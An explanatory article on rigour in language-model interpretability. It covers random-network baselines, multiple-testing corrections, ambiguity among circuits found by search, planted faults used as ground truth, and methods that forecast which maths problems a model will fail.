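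One team entered the variable track with two non-linear versions of DAS. On questions about cities, each raised Llama's average IIA from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The simpler version was also tested on the carry, where it scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, so newer entries may have beaten these scores.

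The non-linear methods may have found variables that a rotation misses, or they may have supplied part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues had already shown that flexible maps can align an algorithm even with a random network. The more complex entry used its extra network only during training, which may reduce this risk, and the simpler entry did about as well. Neither fact rules it out, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls. If the 12-point gain for countries also appeared in copies of Llama with random weights, it would not be evidence about the trained model.

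### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Its main demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict the review's sentiment better than chance.

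The proposed remedy is to state an alternative hypothesis and test it. For example, a researcher could ask whether a network with the same architecture and random weights would give an equally good result. She applies the whole method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below 0.05.

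The researchers tried this on the ordinary, trained BERT, using 100 random networks for comparison. Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because the test measures what training added, and much of the information is already in the words and passes through random layers.

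The right alternative depends on the question. Randomising a single layer, for instance, shows whether the result depends on that layer. The researcher should also report how uncertain the result is, for example by repeating the whole analysis on resampled prompts. Ranking in the top three in 95 of 100 repetitions is much better evidence for a head than ranking first in a single analysis.

### Testing 784 heads

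Suppose a researcher tests each of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 attention heads, at a 1% significance level, for a difference in activity between problems the model solves and problems it gets wrong. Even if no head really differs, she should expect about eight false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or more than 99.9%. A paper that reported only the three strongest results could look convincing even if all three were false positives.

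The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each head would then need a p-value below 0.01/784, or about 0.000013. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 1% or less, but it can miss real effects.

She could also shuffle which problems count as failures 100 times, repeating the search over all 784 heads after each shuffle and recording only the largest difference. If the largest difference in the real data exceeds all 100 of these, p is 1/101 for the search as a whole. Testing the selected heads on new problems also helps, because of eight false positives, only 0.08 on average would pass a second test at the 1% level.

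These corrections deal only with chance. If the failed problems are longer, a head that responds to length will pass every correction even if it caused none of the errors.

### Many faithful circuits

A network may also have several routes to the same answer. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The network still gives the right output if a researcher removes one of the units, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit may return A alone or B alone. Changing one unit at a time shows that both circuits are incomplete. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, but a circuit containing only B would still output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way.

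*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found similar ambiguity in language models. In the main task, a model had to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, so the answer to "A B C D … A B C" is D. The researchers used ACDC to extract 75 circuits, running three searches for each of five word sets in each of five Pythia models. Four of the sets differed in how common their words were, and the fifth was a mixture.

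Repeating a search with new words from the same set changed the circuit far more than switching to words of a different frequency. Only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, although each circuit did almost equally well on the words from the other searches. The circuits also seemed to specialise by word frequency, but the effect was small. In all five models, circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequency (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model).

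Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections found for only one set of words to those shared by all five sets. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on the set where they were found, so most of the apparent specialisation was an artefact of the search.

"One mechanism" still slightly overstates the result. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. The study also didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

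The score also depends on whether the evaluation keeps only the selected connections or adds others from the same components. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one of them belongs to the circuit. For the connections shared by all five sets, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the evaluation includes connections that the search discarded.

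Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a known difference in mechanism. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. After they confirmed by ablation that the two rules depended on different components, their analysis detected the difference.

A researcher who extracts one circuit from solved problems and another from failed ones should therefore expect the two circuits to differ. Before attributing the failures to that difference, she needs to know how much two circuits from solved problems differ, and how well each circuit works on the other's problems.

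### Do small tests carry over?

All these benchmarks test methods on behavior much simpler than the reasoning researchers want to explain. The tasks in MIB have short answers, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. In a long chain of thought, a model can store values in its text, check its work and return to a mistake hundreds of tokens later. A method that finds every planted circuit in a small network might find nothing useful when applied to such reasoning.

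*InterpBench* argues for the narrower claim that a method that fails on its networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced models. This is plausible, but individual patching gives reason for caution, since it did badly on MIB's known circuit and very well on GPT-2. Either the faithful circuit it found in GPT-2 was the wrong one, or MIB's planted circuit was unusually hard for this method. Failure on a known circuit should therefore count heavily against a method but not automatically disqualify it, while success only justifies a harder test.

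### Planting a reasoning fault

A harder test would put the known mechanism in a model that writes out long calculations, such as one that reliably adds long lists of numbers. Researchers could modify some copies of the model so that a chosen component drops the carry whenever the previous step also had one. They would then intervene directly on that component to confirm that it causes the errors. A second group of copies would get a harmless modification of the same size, and a third would make random errors at the same rate as the faulty copies.

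Someone who doesn't know which copy is which would then apply the method. In the faulty copies, the method should identify the component and the condition that triggers the error, and restoring the carry there should correct the answers. In the other two groups, it should detect no dropped carry. A handful of copies isn't enough, because even 20 harmless copies without a false alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

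The researchers should repeat the test with new prompts, different random seeds and longer lists. The connections may vary between repetitions, but a repair found in one should work on the problems from another. If the method indicates a dropped carry as often in the copies with random slips as in the faulty ones, it can't show that a dropped carry explains the errors of a model where the cause is unknown.

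## Predicting which problems a model will fail

An ordinary model has no planted fault to check an explanation against, but a researcher can test her explanation by using it to predict which new problems the model will get wrong. If the explanation is that the model drops the carry, for example, the model should get 27 + 64 wrong and 21 + 64 right. Predicting errors is harder than explaining ones she has already seen, because she can't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

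People can often forecast a model's failures without explaining them. Anyone could guess, for example, that a model will do worse on longer problems. A successful forecast therefore supports an explanation only if it is better than the forecasts people could make without that explanation.

### A competition on robust reasoning

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad-level maths problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion competition planned to open in July 2026. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions of it.

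Mathematicians produce the altered versions by turning each problem into a symbolic template, with a short program that calculates the answer. In the published example, point X lies on side AC of triangle ABC so that BX bisects the angle at B. Y is another point on the circle through A, B and X, with CY = CX. The line XY meets BC at E. The solver has to write the length BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

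The template leaves the three side lengths blank. With BC = 25, CA = 30 and AB = 11, the program's steps are:

- CX = BC × CA / (BC + AB) = 20.83, by the angle bisector theorem.
- The circle meets the line BC at B and at a second point D, where CD = CX × CA / BC = 25.
- CE = (BC × CD + CX²) / (BC + CD) = 21.18.
- BE = BC − CE = 3.82, or 275/72, so the answer is 347.

For these numbers CD equals BC, so D is the same point as B and the circle only touches the line. A model that wrongly assumed this always happens would still get the right answer, 347. If AB changes to 10, the right answer becomes 2,122, but that assumption gives 423.

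The published program tries only denominators below 1,000. If AB is 12, which the template's constraints allow, the exact denominator is 2,701, so the program returns the wrong total. The organisers need to screen out values like this, or they will mark correct answers as failures.

Other alterations change the wording, names or setting, or add typos or irrelevant information. Experts also write versions that exploit mathematical conventions, and versions with a premise missing, so that no answer exists. When the organisers reworded the triangle problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 60% on the original and 30% with typos. These figures are round, so each probably comes from ten attempts. If so, Gemini gave nine right answers across the two versions. Dividing those at random between the versions would give the original at least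 six about 18% of the time, so a single drop of this size is weak evidence that an alteration affects accuracy.

Each example in the competition combines a problem, a model and a kind of alteration. The label formula classifies a model as not robust if it solves the original problem but fails on most altered versions. The accompanying text requires a robust model to solve every altered version, so a model that solves six out of ten would be robust by the formula but not by the text. Štefánik and colleagues plan to leave out borderline cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than judging an arbitrary problem.

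The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing, with half of each set previously unpublished. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 training examples and 240 test examples, but the test examples share only 30 problems. A method that scored 69% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points if the 240 examples were independent, and about 17 points if, on each problem, it were either right about all eight models or wrong about all eight. The organisers plan to estimate uncertainty by resampling examples, but resampling whole problems would be safer.

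An earlier design, described on the website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, gave entrants one of two models for each problem, one robust and one not. If the same two models were used for many problems, entrants could score well just by recognising the model. The newer design reduces this risk, but every type of model in the private test also appears in the public data, so entrants still benefit from knowing which models are usually robust.

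A search on 7 October 2026 found no results or leaderboard. The proposal schedules the final leaderboard for 1 December.

### What the first baselines show

Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods for predicting which problems DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B would fail. One was a probe on the last token of the problem, and the other was a classifier that used signals of the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought. They trained each method on 90% of a sample and tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The probe reached up to 58.37% accuracy (±7.5) and the confidence classifier up to 69.23% (±10.13), compared with 50% for random guessing.

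They don't define the ± figures, and the conclusion depends on what they mean:

| If ± is | Rough 95% range, probe | Rough 95% range, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation across the ten tests | 53–64% | 62–76% |
| The standard error of the average | 41–75% | 46–92% |
| Already a 95% margin | 51–66% | 59–79% |

Even the narrowest ranges are probably too narrow, because the ten tests share most of their training data. The "up to" scores are the best results from several classifiers, and the probe uses the best layer, so part of each score may be luck. Štefánik and colleagues also don't report how many examples they used or how many were robust. If 60% were robust, always answering "robust" would score higher than the probe.

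The confidence signals probably contain some information about robustness, while the probe may contain none. The scores don't establish that confidence is the better predictor. They also don't show that activations are less informative than confidence, because the probe could use only the problem, while the confidence classifier could use the whole chain of thought.

The rules allow entrants to use any statistics about the model, including its outputs, so the winner may not need to study the model's internals. For example, a method could reword the problem several times and check whether the model's answers agree. The published rules don't seem to forbid this, and they allow an hour on eight GPUs for each problem. A method that uses the model's internals would have to beat this approach before anyone could credit its success to a better understanding of the model.

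### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used mechanisms that researchers had already identified to predict when a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be right on unfamiliar inputs.

One of their five tasks was to pick the name that a sentence mentions only once, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Using distributed alignment search, they located a variable that records whether the right name came first or second. Suppose the sentence now has Chinese names, and the model answers with the second one. Huang and colleagues copy the part of the activation that should hold the position into runs on k other sentences, all of which the model solved. If that part holds "second", the model should now give the second name in those sentences too. The score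 is

(number of swaps that produce the predicted name) / k.

Counterfactual simulation predicts that the model's answer is right when the score is high, because a high score suggests that the usual mechanism produced the answer. The method doesn't need the correct answer to the new problem or any examples of failures.

They compared it with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to predict whether the answer was right. In each test, half of the model's answers were wrong. These are AUROC scores, using the best version of each method where there were several:

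| Change to the input | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names instead of English ones | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| A distracting extra option in multiple-choice questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| A reworded request about Harry Potter passages | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had less of an advantage in unaltered settings. On ordinary questions about prices, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but changing the currency lowered the probe's score far more. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation, at 0.81 against 0.79.

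However, counterfactual simulation runs the model k extra times for each problem. A fairer comparison would give the confidence method the same computing time, for instance to sample k answers and check whether they agree.

The method can also miss errors inside the mechanism. If the model stores "first" when the right name is second, and Huang and colleagues infer the expected position from the model's answer, the swaps will match that wrong answer and the score will be high. Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but hardly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later goes wrong.

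To use this method on olympiad problems, researchers would first have to find the mechanism. Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge of it is enough, since they used only the position of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions on many subjects. That position may help predict whether the model will select the right option, but it doesn't show how the model worked out the mathematics.

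### A signal that predicts a rule without supporting it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that an internal pattern can predict a model's behaviour even if it works against that behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that the brackets were properly nested. For example, "(())" passes both tests and "(()" fails both. They left out strings such as "())(", which pass the first test but fail the second, so a model's answers on these strings show which rule it follows.

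All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they disagreed about new kinds. To predict how each model would behave, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings, but 32% of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

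They then tested predictions on models they had held out, including models with combinations of depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) that the predictor had never seen. The AUROC scores were:

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
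| Training settings alone: depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For held-out models chosen at random, training settings were a better predictor than the models' internals. Attention patterns were more useful only when the training settings were new.

Li and colleagues next made every head spread its attention evenly. If the heads supported the nesting rule, models that had them should then have followed it less often. Models with one kind of head did, but models with another, equally predictive kind followed the rule more often, so those heads had been suppressing it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. One kind of head predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but removing these heads had almost no effect on that choice.

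In the bracket experiment, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. Ablating a component may therefore change little on problems the model solves, even if the component matters on the problems it fails.

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow, rather than which problems it would fail. For a model that only counts, though, the rule determines every answer, since the model will accept all the badly nested strings. Their predictions also relied on hundreds of models trained on the same task, and no such set exists for frontier models.

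### Is a good forecast enough?

Low confidence may predict that a model will get 27 + 64 wrong, but the cause could be a missed carry, a misread digit or strange wording. The prediction is enough to decide which answers a person should check, but a developer would need to find the cause to know what to repair.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a method that predicts failures also identifies their cause. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" approach, which improves methods against a measurable stand-in for what researchers care about rather than trying to explain the model's behaviour. On this view, a method that detects more failures is better, whether or not it identifies a cause. Li and colleagues defend a similar position, pointing out that geneticists used correlations to link red hair to differences in painkiller tolerance, and that causal experiments can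 mislead too. In their bracket models, the intervention's effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24.

Joshi and colleagues ask when success on the stand-in will carry over to new conditions, without rejecting usefulness as a goal. Some circuits, for example, matter on the test set but are brittle when the inputs change. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal methods can help specify when a result should generalise, and that these methods complement the pragmatic approach.

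The bracket experiment supports both sides. A researcher who judged predictors only on random held-out models would have chosen the training settings, which were almost worthless for new combinations of settings. This is the kind of failure that concerns Joshi and colleagues. But attention patterns still predicted behaviour under new settings, even though some of them worked against the rule they predicted. A signal can therefore generalise without causing the behaviour, though the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that a known causal role often helps.

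*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to connect the two standards. In its example from machine translation, an internal signal might represent gender or only a profession that correlates with gender. Repeating the original experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar data. Forecasts can therefore help identify a cause if the researcher chooses cases where rival explanations predict different results.

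### Forecasting the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher concludes from a model's activations that it solves the triangle problem by assuming that the circle touches BC. Before running the model on new side lengths, she should publish the chance of failure and the wrong answer she expects for each version. For AB = 10, she would predict the answer 423, whereas a confidence score might predict only that the model will fail. She should also set her rules for excluding unclear cases beforehand, so that she can't drop the failures she didn't foresee.

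The researcher should compare her predictions with others made for the same problems without her explanation. One set could be based on the model's confidence and another on its past accuracy on similar problems. A third could come from rewording each problem and checking whether the model's answers agree, using as much computing time as her method does. A language model that reads only the problem and the written solution should also make predictions, because the mistaken assumption may be plain from the text.

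The test should include new numbers in the same triangle and new geometry problems in which the same assumption would lead to an error. It should also include problems where the researcher's explanation predicts success but the model has low confidence. If her forecasts are no better than the other forecasts, studying the activations has not improved the prediction. If she predicts the failures well but the model rarely gives the wrong answers she expected, she has found a useful warning sign, but her explanation of the failures is wrong.
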